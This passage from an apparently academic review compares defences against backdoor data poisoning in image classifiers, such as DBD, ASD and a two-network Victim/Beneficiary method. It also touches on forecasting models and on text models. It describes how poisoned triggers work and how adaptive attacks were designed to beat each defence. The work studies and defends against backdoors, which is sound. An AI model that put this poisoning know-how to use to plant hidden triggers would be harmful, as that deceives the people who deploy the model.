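$$\mathrm{Sharpen}(p, T)_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ here is a different constant from the one in SimCLR. At $T = 0.5$, the value that both Berthelot and colleagues and Huang and colleagues use, the exponent is 2. The squares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). The network originally gave "truck" twice the probability of "automobile", and sharpening makes it four times. The sharpened guess is the pseudo-label, which the training step holds fixed while it changes the network's predictions to fit.

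The fourth step, called MixUp, blends each image with a second one, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$x' = \lambda' x_1 + (1-\lambda')x_2, \qquad p' = \lambda' p_1 + (1-\lambda')p_2$$

MixMatch draws a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and sets $\lambda'$ to the larger of $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, so the blend is always closer to the first image. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the second image is a trusted cat, the result is nine tenths truck and one tenth cat, with the label (0.70, 0.18, 0.12). The second image comes from a shuffled pool of all the copies in the batch. Two thirds of that pool are copies of suspect images, so even a trusted image is usually blended with a suspect one.

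Finally, MixMatch computes one loss for the blends that started from trusted images and another for those that started from suspect images:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_X + \lambda_U \mathcal{L}_U$$

$\mathcal{L}_X$ is the ordinary cross-entropy. $\mathcal{L}_U$ is the squared difference between the pseudo-label and the network's output, averaged over images and classes. Berthelot and colleagues chose squared error for the pseudo-labels because, unlike cross-entropy, it has an upper limit: the squared differences for one image add up to at most 2, however wrong the pseudo-label is.

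The weight $\lambda_U$ sets how much the guessed labels count in the loss. Berthelot and colleagues set it to 75 on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues set it to 15, and to 6 on their ImageNet subset, although they describe their settings as those of the original MixMatch paper. They give no reason for the lower values. One plausible reason is that DBD has far more labelled images than MixMatch was designed for, and so depends less on the guessed labels.

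Each of these steps lowers the error rate. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled, Berthelot and colleagues measured an error rate of 6.00% for the full method. It rose to 8.06% with one copy of each unlabelled image instead of two, 10.59% without sharpening and 10.97% without MixUp.

### What an image without its label can teach

The pseudo-label for the poisoned truck is mostly "truck", so the network trains on an image that has the square on it and a nearly correct label. This adds one more truck to the training data and gives the network a counterexample to the attacker's rule that a square means a cat. Deleting the image would also remove the false label, but it would not provide the counterexample.

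Keeping a clean hard sample helps in a different way. Suppose the sort puts a picture of a cat in an odd pose into the suspect set. If the network classifies one crop as a cat and is unsure about another, the averaged and sharpened guess will favour "cat" for both, and the network learns that cats can hold that pose. Wrong guesses are most likely on hard images, which is a reason to prefer squared error and a modest weight.

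Berthelot and colleagues provide strong evidence that unlabelled images are valuable when labels are scarce. On CIFAR-10, MixMatch reached an error rate of 11.08% with only 250 labels (25 per class) and 6.24% with 4,000. The same network had an error rate of 4.17% with all 50,000 labels. The possible gain therefore shrinks as the number of labels grows, and is smaller for DBD, which keeps 25,000 labels.

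DBD's trusted labels may each improve accuracy less than randomly chosen labels would. Berthelot and colleagues chose MixMatch's labelled images at random, while DBD keeps the labels of the images that are easiest for the current model. With 25,000 trusted labels, DBD's error rate under the patch attack was 7.59%, which is higher than MixMatch's with 4,000 random ones. The two experiments used different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a label on an easy image adds little.

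The unlabelled images can help only if the network's features are clean at the start, because the network has to make a reasonable prediction for a triggered image. If it has already learned the backdoor, it will predict "cat" for a truck with the trigger square, and sharpening will raise the probability of that wrong label.

### Results on three image datasets

Huang and colleagues tested DBD mainly on CIFAR-10 and on a subset of ImageNet with 30 classes, 38,939 training images and 1,500 test images. Each cell below gives benign accuracy, then attack success rate, both in per cent. The two clean-label rows differ in how strongly the attacker distorts the images.

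| Dataset and attack | Undefended | DBD | Change in benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 94.92 / 100 | 92.41 / 0.96 | −2.51 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 94.14 / 98.25 | 92.18 / 1.73 | −1.96 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 94.29 / 98.64 | 91.20 / 0.39 | −3.09 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label, weaker distortion | 94.90 / 99.33 | 89.67 / 0.01 | −5.23 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label, stronger distortion | 94.82 / 99.19 | 91.45 / 0.34 | −3.37 |
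| ImageNet subset, patch | 80.23 / 90.49 | 80.99 / 0.26 | +0.76 |
| ImageNet subset, blended | 82.07 / 95.57 | 81.63 / 0.16 | −0.44 |
| ImageNet subset, WaNet | 80.98 / 96.22 | 82.05 / 0.33 | +1.07 |

The attack success rate is below 2% in every row. Huang and colleagues write that benign accuracy fell by less than 2% under poison-label attacks, but on CIFAR-10 this is true for the blended attack and not for the patch attack or WaNet.

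On the ImageNet subset, DBD seems to cause no loss of accuracy. But with 1,500 test images, chance alone moves each accuracy figure by about one point, as much as any of the three changes. The undefended network also trained for 90 epochs, while DBD used 100 epochs of SimCLR, 10 for the last layers and 80 of fine-tuning. This longer training may account for some of the accuracy on this harder dataset, and it would probably have helped a network trained on clean data too. On a third dataset, photographs of 30 people's faces, DBD lost between 0.06 and 2.09 points of accuracy, and the attack success rate was at most 0.17%.

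Neural cleanse, a repair method, sometimes kept more accuracy than DBD. It reconstructs a likely trigger from the trained model and then trains the model to ignore that trigger. It had the advantage of a verified clean set equal to 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, its benign accuracy was higher than DBD's under the patch attack (94.25%) and the blended attack (93.01%), but these attacks also succeeded more often than they did against DBD (2.33% and 5.70% of the time). WaNet still succeeded against neural cleanse 98.52% of the time.

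Huang and colleagues also varied the position and size of the patch on CIFAR-10, and in every case they tried, DBD kept the attack success rate under 2% and benign accuracy above 92%. It still worked at a poisoning rate of 20%. They then designed an attack against DBD itself, in which the attacker has the whole clean dataset, trains a SimCLR body on it, and optimises a trigger as large as the image so that the poisoned images form their own cluster in that body's features. This attack succeeded 99.70% of the time against an undefended network but only 1.02% of the time against DBD. Huang and colleagues think the trigger lost its effect because the defender trained a new body from a different random start. An attacker who optimised against many bodies at once might do better, but they did not test this.

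Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also found a loss of accuracy in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, where they independently tested DBD against seven attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. Benign accuracy was 1.8 to 5.7 points lower than in the undefended networks, close to the range in the table. Some of the attacks succeeded despite the defense.

### Comparison with deleting the suspects

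Huang and colleagues also compared the sorting in DBD's second stage with two older detectors, spectral signatures and activation clustering, which look for unusual groups of samples inside a trained network. They deleted the samples that each detector flagged and trained normally on the rest. Spectral signatures missed so much of the poison that every attack still succeeded more than 98% of the time. Activation clustering removed all the poison in the patch and blended attacks, but benign accuracy fell to 85.90% and 77.17%. It found none of the WaNet poison.

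Under the patch attack, activation clustering probably deleted the whole cat class. It removed 7,500 images, which equals the 2,500 poisoned images plus the 5,000 real cats in the training set. A network trained without the label "cat" gets every cat wrong, which limits its accuracy to 90%. It also never predicts "cat" for a triggered image, which would explain why the attack success rate was exactly zero.

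This comparison favours DBD because the detectors were so imprecise. A defender with a better detector would lose far less accuracy. When Yang and colleagues removed exactly the poisoned samples from CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by only a tenth of a point.

### Where the backdoor goes and where the accuracy returns

Huang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of DBD to see what each does. The table gives benign accuracy and attack success rate on CIFAR-10, in per cent. For the second row, they trained the body with labels in the ordinary way and kept the rest of the pipeline, including the sorting and MixMatch. For the fourth row, they trained the last layers of the frozen model further on the trusted half alone.

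| Variant | Patch | WaNet | Blended | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.92 / 100 | 94.29 / 98.64 | 94.14 / 98.25 | 94.82 / 99.19 |
| DBD with a body trained on labels | 93.66 / 100 | 81.91 / 98.40 | 93.47 / 99.93 | 90.70 / 98.50 |
| Frozen SimCLR body, last layers trained on all samples | 82.34 / 5.12 | 81.15 / 7.08 | 82.30 / 6.24 | 81.81 / 5.43 |
| Same, last layers trained further on the trusted half | 78.94 / 4.02 | 78.51 / 5.87 | 78.78 / 3.70 | 77.44 / 1.44 |
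| Full DBD | 92.41 / 0.96 | 91.20 / 0.39 | 92.18 / 1.73 | 91.45 / 0.34 |

Semi-supervised fine-tuning does not remove a backdoor, as the second row shows. When the body was trained with labels, the patch attack succeeded every time and the other three succeeded at least 98.4% of the time, despite the sorting and 190 epochs of MixMatch. Poisoned samples have a very low loss after ordinary training, so the sort probably put most of them in the trusted half with their false labels intact. Any that landed in the suspect half would have received "cat" as their pseudo-label, because the network had already learned to classify them as cats. The protection in DBD comes from learning the features without labels.

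The attack success rate falls from 5.12% to 0.96% under the patch attack during the last stage of the full method, but much of this fall may come from the classifier becoming more accurate rather than from purification. The frozen model misclassified 17.66% of ordinary test images. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would call about 2% of non-cat images cats without any trigger, and the rate is probably higher because "cat" is a hard class.

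Under the patch attack, the frozen model was 12.58 points less accurate than the undefended one, and the last stage recovered 10.07 of those points, or four fifths. Under the other three attacks, it raised accuracy by between 9.6 and 10.1 points.

The second row also hints at why DBD did not recover the remaining 2.51 points. The same last stage reached 93.66% when it started from a body trained on labels, which is halfway between DBD and no defence. This suggests that half of the remaining loss comes from starting with weaker features and half from the last stage itself. Results for the other attacks do not consistently support this. Under WaNet, the variant with a labelled body reached only 81.91%, about nine points less than full DBD, and Huang and colleagues do not explain why.

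The fourth row is Huang and colleagues' evidence that suspect images are useful. Training the last layers on the trusted half alone reduced the attack success rate a little, but it lowered benign accuracy by 2.6 to 4.4 points. They attribute the drop to the loss of the low-ranked samples and conclude that a defender should keep the information in them. The explanation is reasonable, since a classifier that sees only easy examples learns less about the boundaries between classes. However, it concerns only the last layers on top of a frozen body, and DBD goes on to change that body.

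### The missing comparison

Benign accuracy under the patch attack rises from 78.94% in the fourth row to 92.41% with the full method, which makes several changes at once. It trains the whole network instead of the last layers, brings back the suspect images without their labels, blends images with MixUp, and re-sorts the data after every epoch.

Any of these changes could raise accuracy. Unfreezing the network is the most obvious candidate, because it lets 25,000 mostly correct labels adapt the SimCLR features to the classes. Huang and colleagues mention this benefit, describing it as better "compatibility between the feature extractor and the simple classifier". They report no variant that fine-tunes the whole network on the trusted half alone. If such a variant used the same number of epochs, the same re-sorting and MixUp among the trusted images, the difference between its accuracy and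 92.41% would be the contribution of the unlabelled images.

Accuracy stayed relatively high when the trusted set was cut from 25,000 to 15,000 labels. This is indirect evidence that images are useful without their labels, since accuracy should have dropped noticeably if it depended on the labels alone. Huang and colleagues credit both the quality of the SimCLR features and the semi-supervised fine-tuning, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

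### A later study that separates the two

The closest available comparison comes from Zhu and colleagues, whose defence trains two networks. The first, the "Victim", is deliberately trained to learn the backdoor. After a short warm-up, it makes high-confidence predictions on poisoned images and low-confidence predictions on most others, so the defender marks the high-confidence images as suspect and trusts the rest. The second network, the "Beneficiary", trains first on the trusted images and later uses the suspect ones without their labels.

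Zhu and colleagues added the parts of this defence one at a time on CIFAR-10. They first trained the whole network on the trusted images alone. They then added AttentionMix, a strong form of image blending that mixes the regions a network relies on most, to break up undetected triggers. Finally, they added the suspect images by standard semi-supervised training, citing MixMatch. The "dynamic" attack in the table uses a different trigger for each image.

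| Training | Patch | WaNet | Blended | Clean-label | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.36 / 100 | 94.21 / 95.84 | 94.57 / 99.76 | 94.98 / 96.93 | 94.66 / 95.18 |
| Trusted images only | 93.50 / 10.01 | 92.92 / 90.97 | 93.47 / 76.70 | 93.63 / 2.70 | 93.80 / 93.04 |
| Trusted images with AttentionMix | 92.27 / 0.42 | 91.58 / 25.16 | 92.72 / 1.42 | 93.09 / 2.09 | 93.08 / 50.01 |
| Same, with unlabelled suspect images | 93.88 / 1.21 | 93.31 / 1.23 | 94.56 / 1.52 | 94.43 / 3.29 | 94.32 / 28.79 |

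Adding the unlabelled images raised benign accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points in all five attacks. The whole network was trained in every setup compared, so unfreezing cannot explain this gain. The gain over plain training on the trusted images was smaller, at 0.4 to 1.1 points, because AttentionMix had first lowered accuracy somewhat.

Plain training on the trusted images came within 1.4 points of the undefended network's accuracy. If DBD behaves the same way, most of the ten points that its last stage recovers come from training the whole network on labels, and the unlabelled images add the last point or two. A gain that small still matters when accuracy is this high. Under the patch attack, the unlabelled images reduced the error rate on ordinary images from 7.73% to 6.12%, removing about a fifth of the mistakes.

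The table also supports the idea that training on triggered images can teach a network to ignore the trigger. Under WaNet, many poisoned images had remained in the trusted set, and the attack success rate fell from 25.16% to 1.23% after the suspect images were added back. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the network giving the triggered images their true classes as pseudo-labels. Under the patch attack, the success rate rose slightly, from 0.42% to 1.21%, and they suspect this was because a few poisoned images received the target label.

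A second comparison in the same paper overstates the value of the last stage, which adds the suspect images. Zhu and colleagues report that the Beneficiary's accuracy under the patch attack rises from 89.87% to 93.96% in this stage, or 4.1 points. But the stage also includes 100 more epochs of training at lower learning rates, which would improve almost any network. In the step-by-step table, the unlabelled images account for only 1.6 points.

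These figures may still understate what the unlabelled images contribute to DBD, because the two defences treat different images as suspect. Zhu and colleagues suspect the images that a network learns fastest, so their suspect set contains easy clean images along with the poisoned ones, and their trusted set keeps the hard images with their labels. DBD keeps the labels on the easy half and removes them from the hard half. A network trained only on DBD's trusted images would never see most of the hard ones, and the drop of 2.6 to 4.4 points in the last-layer experiment suggests that the resulting loss of accuracy could be substantial. However, the network's guesses about hard images are less reliable, which limits how much of that loss MixMatch can recover.

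## Re-sorting the data during training, and repairing a trained model

Like DBD, later defences train on suspect images without their labels, but they sort the images differently or start from a different network. Gao and colleagues' adaptive splitting (ASD) came within one percentage point of the accuracy of undefended networks on CIFAR-10. It was about two points more accurate than DBD and took less than a quarter of DBD's training time, although part of that saving depends on how long DBD's first stage runs.

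### DivideMix and ordinary label noise

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) introduced the combination of sample splitting and MixMatch to train classifiers on data with ordinary labelling mistakes. Backdoor defences adopted the combination later.

DivideMix trains two networks on all the labels for a few epochs (ten on CIFAR-10), then computes the cross-entropy of every sample and fits two bell curves to the losses. A sample's clean probability, $w$, is the probability that it belongs to the curve with the lower average. Samples with $w$ of at least 0.5 normally keep their labels, and the rest become unlabelled. The number of samples that keep their labels therefore depends on the data, whereas in DBD it is always half.

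A network that trains on its own split tends to repeat its mistakes. Once a mislabelled image enters the trusted set, the network fits the wrong label, the image's loss falls, and the image stays in the set. DivideMix therefore trains two networks, each on the split computed from the other's losses. The networks start from different random weights and make different errors, so each can filter out some of the other's.

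DivideMix also changes MixMatch in two ways. It takes the pseudo-label of an unlabelled image from the average prediction of both networks, and it adjusts the labels of the trusted images:

$$\bar{y} = w\,y + (1-w)\,p$$

Here $y$ is the given label and $p$ is the network's prediction. Suppose an image labelled "cat" has $w = 0.6$, and the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1. The adjusted label is 0.64 cat and 0.36 truck, which MixMatch then sharpens. The adjustment reduces the influence of a doubtful label even when the image stays in the trusted set.

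*SemiNLL* (2020) treats DivideMix as one case of a template that combines a rule for selecting samples with a semi-supervised method. One variant re-sorts the data in every mini-batch, so the network has already improved by the time it sorts the next batch. Backdoor defences of this type fit the same template and differ mostly in the selection rule.

DivideMix's selection rule would probably fail against a backdoor. It assumes that networks learn clean samples before mislabelled ones, but poisoned images have very low losses after ordinary training, so the rule would give them a high probability of being clean. Ordinary label noise can cause a milder form of this problem. When annotators always confuse the same classes, such as deer and horses, the network fits the wrong labels during the first epochs. Most losses then fall close to zero, which makes clean and mislabelled samples hard to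 separate. DivideMix deals with this by penalising confident predictions in those epochs.

### How adaptive splitting sorts the data

Gao and colleagues' method, ASD, uses MixMatch from the first epoch instead of starting with ordinary training, so a poisoned image's false label affects the network only if the image enters the trusted set. ASD therefore doesn't require a SimCLR stage, but the defender needs ten verified images per class. On CIFAR-10, ASD runs for 120 epochs and re-sorts the data after each one.

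ASD starts with the 100 verified images as its trusted set and uses all 50,000 training images as unlabelled data. Every five epochs, it raises the quota for each class by ten and fills it with the lowest-loss images labelled as that class. When this stage ends after 60 epochs, the trusted set contains about 1,200 images.

Gao and colleagues sort within each class because a small trusted set can easily become unbalanced. When they took the lowest-loss images from the whole dataset instead, accuracy collapsed. Growing the trusted set faster raised accuracy sooner but let in many poisoned images, and the defence then failed, especially against WaNet and the clean-label attack.

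For the next 30 epochs, ASD treats the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss as clean, as DBD does. It drops the class quotas because a fixed quota for "cat" would force it to include higher-loss images with that label, where the poisoned ones are, whereas a ranking of the whole dataset can include fewer images labeled "cat". When Gao and colleagues kept the quotas in this stage, the patch attack succeeded at a poisoning rate of 20%.

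The last 30 epochs use the split by loss reduction. ASD makes a temporary copy $f_{\theta'}$ of the current model $f_\theta$, trains it for one epoch on the whole poisoned dataset with all the labels, and computes for each sample

$$\mathcal{L}_1(f_\theta) - \mathcal{L}_1(f_{\theta'})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_1$ is SCE. It trusts the half of the dataset whose loss fell least and discards the copy. The model itself never trains on the untrusted labels.

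This rule can find clean hard samples because it measures how quickly the network learns a label, as well as how badly the label fits at the start:

| Image labelled "cat" | Loss before the epoch | Loss after the epoch | Fall | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cat | Low | Low | Small | Trust |
| Cat in an odd pose | High | Still high | Small | Trust |
| Truck with the trigger | High | Near zero | Large | Suspect |

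Ranking samples by loss would group the cat in an unusual pose with the truck that carries the trigger. One epoch of training separates them, because the model learns to associate the trigger with the label more easily than it does the pose. Anti-backdoor learning uses the same difference to isolate poisoned samples, and ASD uses it to decide which samples to keep.

The copy's training settings matter because it has to learn the trigger without learning the hard images. When Gao and colleagues trained the copy for several epochs, it learned the hard images too, their losses fell, and the defended model became less accurate. Accuracy also dropped with a lower learning rate. They suspect that the copy then fails to learn even the easy images, whose losses barely move, and that these images take places in the trusted set that hard ones could have filled. When only 1% of the data was poisoned,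 updating every layer made the losses of poisoned and clean samples fall by more similar amounts, so more poisoned samples entered the trusted set.

Gao and colleagues describe this step differently in their main text and appendix. According to the main text, they train the last three layers of the copy with the Adam optimiser. According to the appendix, they train the last layer and half of the feature extractor with stochastic gradient descent. Both give a learning rate of 0.015, although the two optimisers normally need very different rates.

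### What the hard images contribute

Without its last stage, ASD reaches about 80% accuracy under the patch, blended and WaNet attacks with 20% of the data poisoned, compared with 93.2% to 93.8% for the full method. Gao and colleagues attribute the 13-point gap to the missing clean hard samples.

That explanation seems incomplete. DBD also treats the lowest-loss half of the data as clean and has no step for finding hard images, yet it averaged 91.5% in Gao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, though at lower poisoning rates. When they introduce ASD's third stage, they also describe the gap to an ordinary network after the first two stages as "small".

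A more likely explanation is that correct labels on hard images mainly speed up training. DBD fine-tunes for 190 epochs and starts from features that SimCLR has already learned. ASD starts without such features, and by epoch 90 it has trained with a large trusted set for only 30 epochs. Another experiment by Gao and colleagues supports this explanation. They ran DBD's last stage for ten epochs before replacing its sorting rule with the split by loss reduction. The stage then needed only 25 epochs to exceed 91% accuracy, with an attack success rate below 4%.

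The new rule does find more hard images. Gao and colleagues counted how many of the 5,000 clean images with the highest loss were in the trusted set during the final 30 epochs. ASD's trusted set had far more of them than DBD's, and both had similarly few poisoned images. If both methods train for long enough, the hard images probably add at most about two points, which is the gap between DBD and ASD.

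### Accuracy and training time

Gao and colleagues tested ASD against six attacks on each dataset: patch, blended, WaNet, clean-label, input-aware and reflection. The input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image, and the reflection attack makes the trigger look like a reflection in glass. Each cell gives the average benign accuracy, then the average attack success rate, in per cent.

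| Dataset | Undefended | ASD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2 / 99.4 | 93.3 / 1.1 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs, 43 classes) | 97.4 / 99.9 | 97.0 / 0.1 |
| ImageNet subset (30 classes) | 80.0 / 90.1 | 82.7 / 0.3 |
| VGGFace2 subset (30 people) | 91.4 / 99.3 | 91.4 / 0.5 |

As with DBD, longer training may explain ASD's higher accuracy on the ImageNet subset, where ASD trained for 120 epochs and the undefended network for 90.

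The choice and number of verified images also affect the results. When Gao and colleagues drew them at random five times, the average accuracy under the patch attack on CIFAR-10 was 92.5%, compared with 93.4% in their main comparison. For three other attacks, the averages were between 92.9% and 93.2%. With five verified images per class instead of ten, the blended attack succeeded 10.4% of the time. With one per class, it succeeded 99.1% of the time. ASD can tolerate a few poisoned images among the verified ones.

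A defender with no verified CIFAR-10 images can start from another dataset. Gao and colleagues trained a network for ten epochs on 100 labelled, clean ImageNet images and the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. They then froze the body of the network and trained the last layer for one epoch on all the poisoned labels. The resulting model was only about 52% accurate, but ASD raised its accuracy to between 92.1% and 92.9% and kept the attack success rate at 3.5% or less.

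ASD also works with semi-supervised methods other than MixMatch. Gao and colleagues tried UDA, which trains the network to give a strongly altered copy of an image the same prediction as a mildly altered one. They also tried ReMixMatch, which extends MixMatch with strong alterations and a task of recognising how far an image has been rotated. Over four attacks on CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 93.3% with MixMatch, 92.3% with UDA and 91.5% with ReMixMatch, and the attack success rate never exceeded 2.8%. Gao and colleagues kept the other settings they had chosen with MixMatch, so UDA and ReMixMatch might do better with their own tuning.

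The table gives the average training time in seconds.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-backdoor learning | 3,200 | 2,275 | 3,855 |
| ASD | 9,990 | 8,210 | 27,030 |
| DBD | 45,850 | 38,637 | 223,100 |

On CIFAR-10, an epoch of MixMatch takes about 80 seconds in both ASD and DBD. ASD is faster because it needs fewer epochs and no SimCLR. But Gao and colleagues ran SimCLR for 1,000 epochs, which took 30,000 of DBD's 45,850 seconds. Huang and colleagues use 100 epochs in their final method, which would cut DBD's total to about 18,850 seconds, a little under twice as long as ASD.

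Anti-backdoor learning is three times as fast as ASD, but it needs tuning for each attack. Gao and colleagues report its best result after trying six values of one setting, and six runs on CIFAR-10 would take 19,200 seconds. A real defender would also struggle to identify the best run, because measuring the attack success rate requires images with the trigger.

Gao and colleagues also designed two attacks against ASD. In the first, the attacker trains a clean model in advance and optimises the trigger so that poisoned images produce small gradients in it, which should make their loss fall slowly in the last stage. This attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on an undefended network and 1.4% of the time under ASD. In the second, the attacker moves the poisoned images close to the target class in the model's features, so that the network will predict the target label for them. This attack succeeded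 1.5% of the time. Gao and colleagues think that a trigger optimised on one model transfers poorly to another.

### A second network that learns the backdoor

ASD keeps the trigger's influence out of the network it uses for sorting, except in the temporary copy. The two-network defence of Zhu and colleagues instead trains its Victim network to learn the backdoor, and uses it to sort the images for the Beneficiary network throughout training. This defence requires no verified images.

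The Victim sorts by prediction entropy, which measures how undecided a prediction is:

$$e = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

With ten classes, a prediction that gives one class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.08. If every class gets 0.1, the entropy is 2.30. Unlike the loss, entropy does not depend on the image's label. Zhu and colleagues found that entropy separated poisoned images from clean ones better than the loss did.

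The Victim trains on all the data for one epoch. Zhu and colleagues then rescale the images' entropies to lie between 0 and 1 and mark as suspect the images whose entropy is below a threshold, which falls to 0.2 over three epochs on CIFAR-10. From then on, the Victim trains only on the suspect images. Its training data therefore contains more and more poison, which makes it more confident about triggered images and delays its learning of the others.

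The Beneficiary, the network the defender will use, trains for 100 epochs on the remaining images. The Victim gradually becomes confident about some clean images too, which shrinks the trusted set, so the Beneficiary trains on each version of the set for five epochs.

During this stage, the Beneficiary trains with AttentionMix, which blends the most influential region of each image with the same area of a second one. Zhu and colleagues compared it with three other blending methods. All four kept the success rates of the patch and blended attacks below 5%. Against WaNet and the dynamic attack, the success rate was about 1% or lower with AttentionMix and between 13% and 53% with the others. However, the other three methods' figures for WaNet are almost identical to their figures for the dynamic attack, so one column of the table is probably a copying error.

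For the last 100 epochs, the Beneficiary also trains on the suspect images with its own pseudo-labels. Any backdoor it has learned would make some of these labels wrong, so Zhu and colleagues subtract the Victim's prediction from the pseudo-label and set any negative value to zero:

$$y' = \mathrm{clip}(\hat{y} - F_v(x),\, 0,\, 1)$$

Here $F_v(x)$ is the Victim's list of probabilities for the image. Suppose the Beneficiary labels the triggered truck "cat" and the Victim gives "cat" a probability of 0.95. The label shrinks to 0.05 cat, and the image has almost no effect on training. If the Beneficiary correctly labels it "truck" and the Victim gives "truck" a probability of 0.02, the label becomes 0.98 truck.

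The subtraction could also weaken correct labels, because the suspect set includes clean images that the Victim has learned to classify confidently. But in Zhu and colleagues' tests, applying the subtraction to the suspect images changed accuracy by less than half a point in either direction, and it cut the success rate of the dynamic attack from 28.79% to 1.43%. They also apply it to the trusted labels, in case some of those are poisoned.

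Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, the complete defence averaged 94.1% accuracy, against 94.7% for undefended networks, and no attack succeeded more than 1.13% of the time. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy ranged from 94.65% to 95.42% under four attacks, and the highest attack success rate was 1.92%. The defence's 0.6-point loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is slightly smaller than ASD's 0.9, but the two studies used different attacks and poisoning rates, so this does not establish which defence is more accurate.

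### Repairing a finished model

DBD, ASD and the two-network defence all train a new classifier from scratch. *From Toxic to Trustworthy* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with a trained model that already has a backdoor. The defender has verified images equal to 5% of the training data (2,500 for CIFAR-10) and also has poisoned data, which the second stage uses without its labels.

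In the first stage, Zhang and colleagues divide the model into sections by depth and attach a small classifier to each section except the deepest. They train all the classifiers on the verified images and also train each shallower section to respond to the same parts of the image as the deepest one. To do this, they map where each section responds by summing the squared activations at each position in the image, then penalise differences between the maps. They remove the extra classifiers after training. They suggest that different sections carry the backdoor to different degrees, so making them agree weakens it. This explanation is an analogy with neural attention distillation, and their experiments do not test the mechanism directly.

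The second stage follows FixMatch, a simpler semi-supervised method than MixMatch. The network classifies a mildly altered copy of each unlabelled image. If its highest probability exceeds a threshold, that class becomes the label for a strongly altered copy of the same image. Otherwise the method skips the image in that step, so poisoned images that the repaired network classifies with low confidence have little influence.

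The table shows benign accuracy and attack success rate, in per cent, averaged over five attacks on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100.

| Stage | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 90.8 / 97.0 | 66.7 / 96.4 |
| After self-distillation | 90.0 / 4.5 | 59.6 / 2.2 |
| After semi-supervised training | 95.2 / 1.9 | 66.2 / 0.7 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that their method makes the model 4.4 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than it was before the repair. But their backdoored models started at only 87.6% to 93.5% accuracy, while the undefended networks in the other studies here reached 94% or 95%. The repaired model's 95.2% is about what an ordinary network achieves on clean data. The extra training probably corrected a poor starting point, and it might have done the same for a model without a backdoor. On CIFAR-100, semi-supervised training recovered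 most, but not all, of the seven points lost in the first stage.

The first stage is essential. When Zhang and colleagues skipped it, the blended attack still succeeded 99.93% of the time after semi-supervised training, and ATTEQ-NN, which chooses the trigger's position according to the features of the data, succeeded 99.36% of the time. DBD failed in the same way when Huang and colleagues trained its body on labels.

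Once the first stage had weakened the backdoor, the amount of poison in the unlabelled data made little difference. Zhang and colleagues raised the poisoned share of that data from zero to 75%, and three of four attacks never succeeded more than 1.3% of the time. ATTEQ-NN succeeded 6.06% of the time with no poison in the unlabelled data and between 9.25% and 10.1% with it. Accuracy changed by less than two points. The method also worked with fewer verified images, with an average attack success rate of about 2% when it had 250, or 0.5% of the training data.

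### Time series and text

Nearly all of this work concerns images. The closest work outside images is *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a defence for time-series forecasting. A forecasting model takes the recent values of many series, called channels, and predicts the next values of each. The channels might be traffic readings from a few hundred road sensors. In the training data, the attacker overwrites a short stretch of some channels with a trigger and the stretch that follows with a chosen pattern, so that the model later predicts this pattern whenever the trigger appears. In the main experiments, the attacker poisons 30% of the channels at 3% of the time points.

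Sorting by loss works badly here because the losses on poisoned and clean stretches became similar within the first few epochs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this happens because the model predicts numbers rather than classes, and because the training examples overlap in time, so poison in one example affects its neighbours. Discarding a whole example would also waste its clean channels.

TimeGuard therefore keeps a separate trusted set for each channel and fills it using two tests. For the first test, it trains a second model to reconstruct the past from the future and selects the examples it reconstructs well, since the attacker's pattern links the past to the future only in the forward direction. For the second, it selects examples that differ from their nearest neighbours, which excludes clusters of similar examples. Nguyen and colleagues show mathematically, for a simplified forecaster,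 that a backdoor works better when the poisoned examples resemble one another. TimeGuard starts with examples that pass both tests and gradually expands each trusted set to half the data, adding the lowest-loss examples among those that differ most from their neighbours.

On the traffic dataset PEMS03, averaged over three forecasting models, error on clean inputs with TimeGuard rose by 1.7% under an attack with a random fixed trigger and by 2.5% under BackTime, a stronger attack that adapts the trigger to the data. On triggered inputs, the defender wants predictions far from the attacker's pattern. TimeGuard increased this distance from 17.8 to 104.7 for the random trigger and from 14.2 to 39.3 for BackTime, while anti-backdoor learning, adapted to forecasting, hardly changed it. TimeGuard did less well on ETTm1, where clean error rose by 8% under the random trigger and 14% under BackTime.

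Like ASD, TimeGuard grows a trusted set during training, but it is not semi-supervised, because it computes its loss only on the trusted examples and does not guess targets for the rest. MixMatch and FixMatch would be hard to apply directly to forecasting. MixMatch sharpens class probabilities and FixMatch compares them with a threshold, but a plain forecast contains only predicted values, without probabilities.

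No published backdoor defence for text classifiers or language models appears to delete the labels of suspect examples and continue training on them semi-supervised. The nearest work, *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, deals with labelling mistakes, not triggers. One reason may be that MixMatch relies on cropping, flipping and blending, which are harmless to most pictures but can change the meaning of a sentence. A language model that writes free text also has no fixed list of classes from which to guess a label. Neither obstacle rules out a defence for text classifiers, since UDA has been applied to text by translating sentences into another language and back.

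## The case for discarding, unlearning or relying on a few trusted samples

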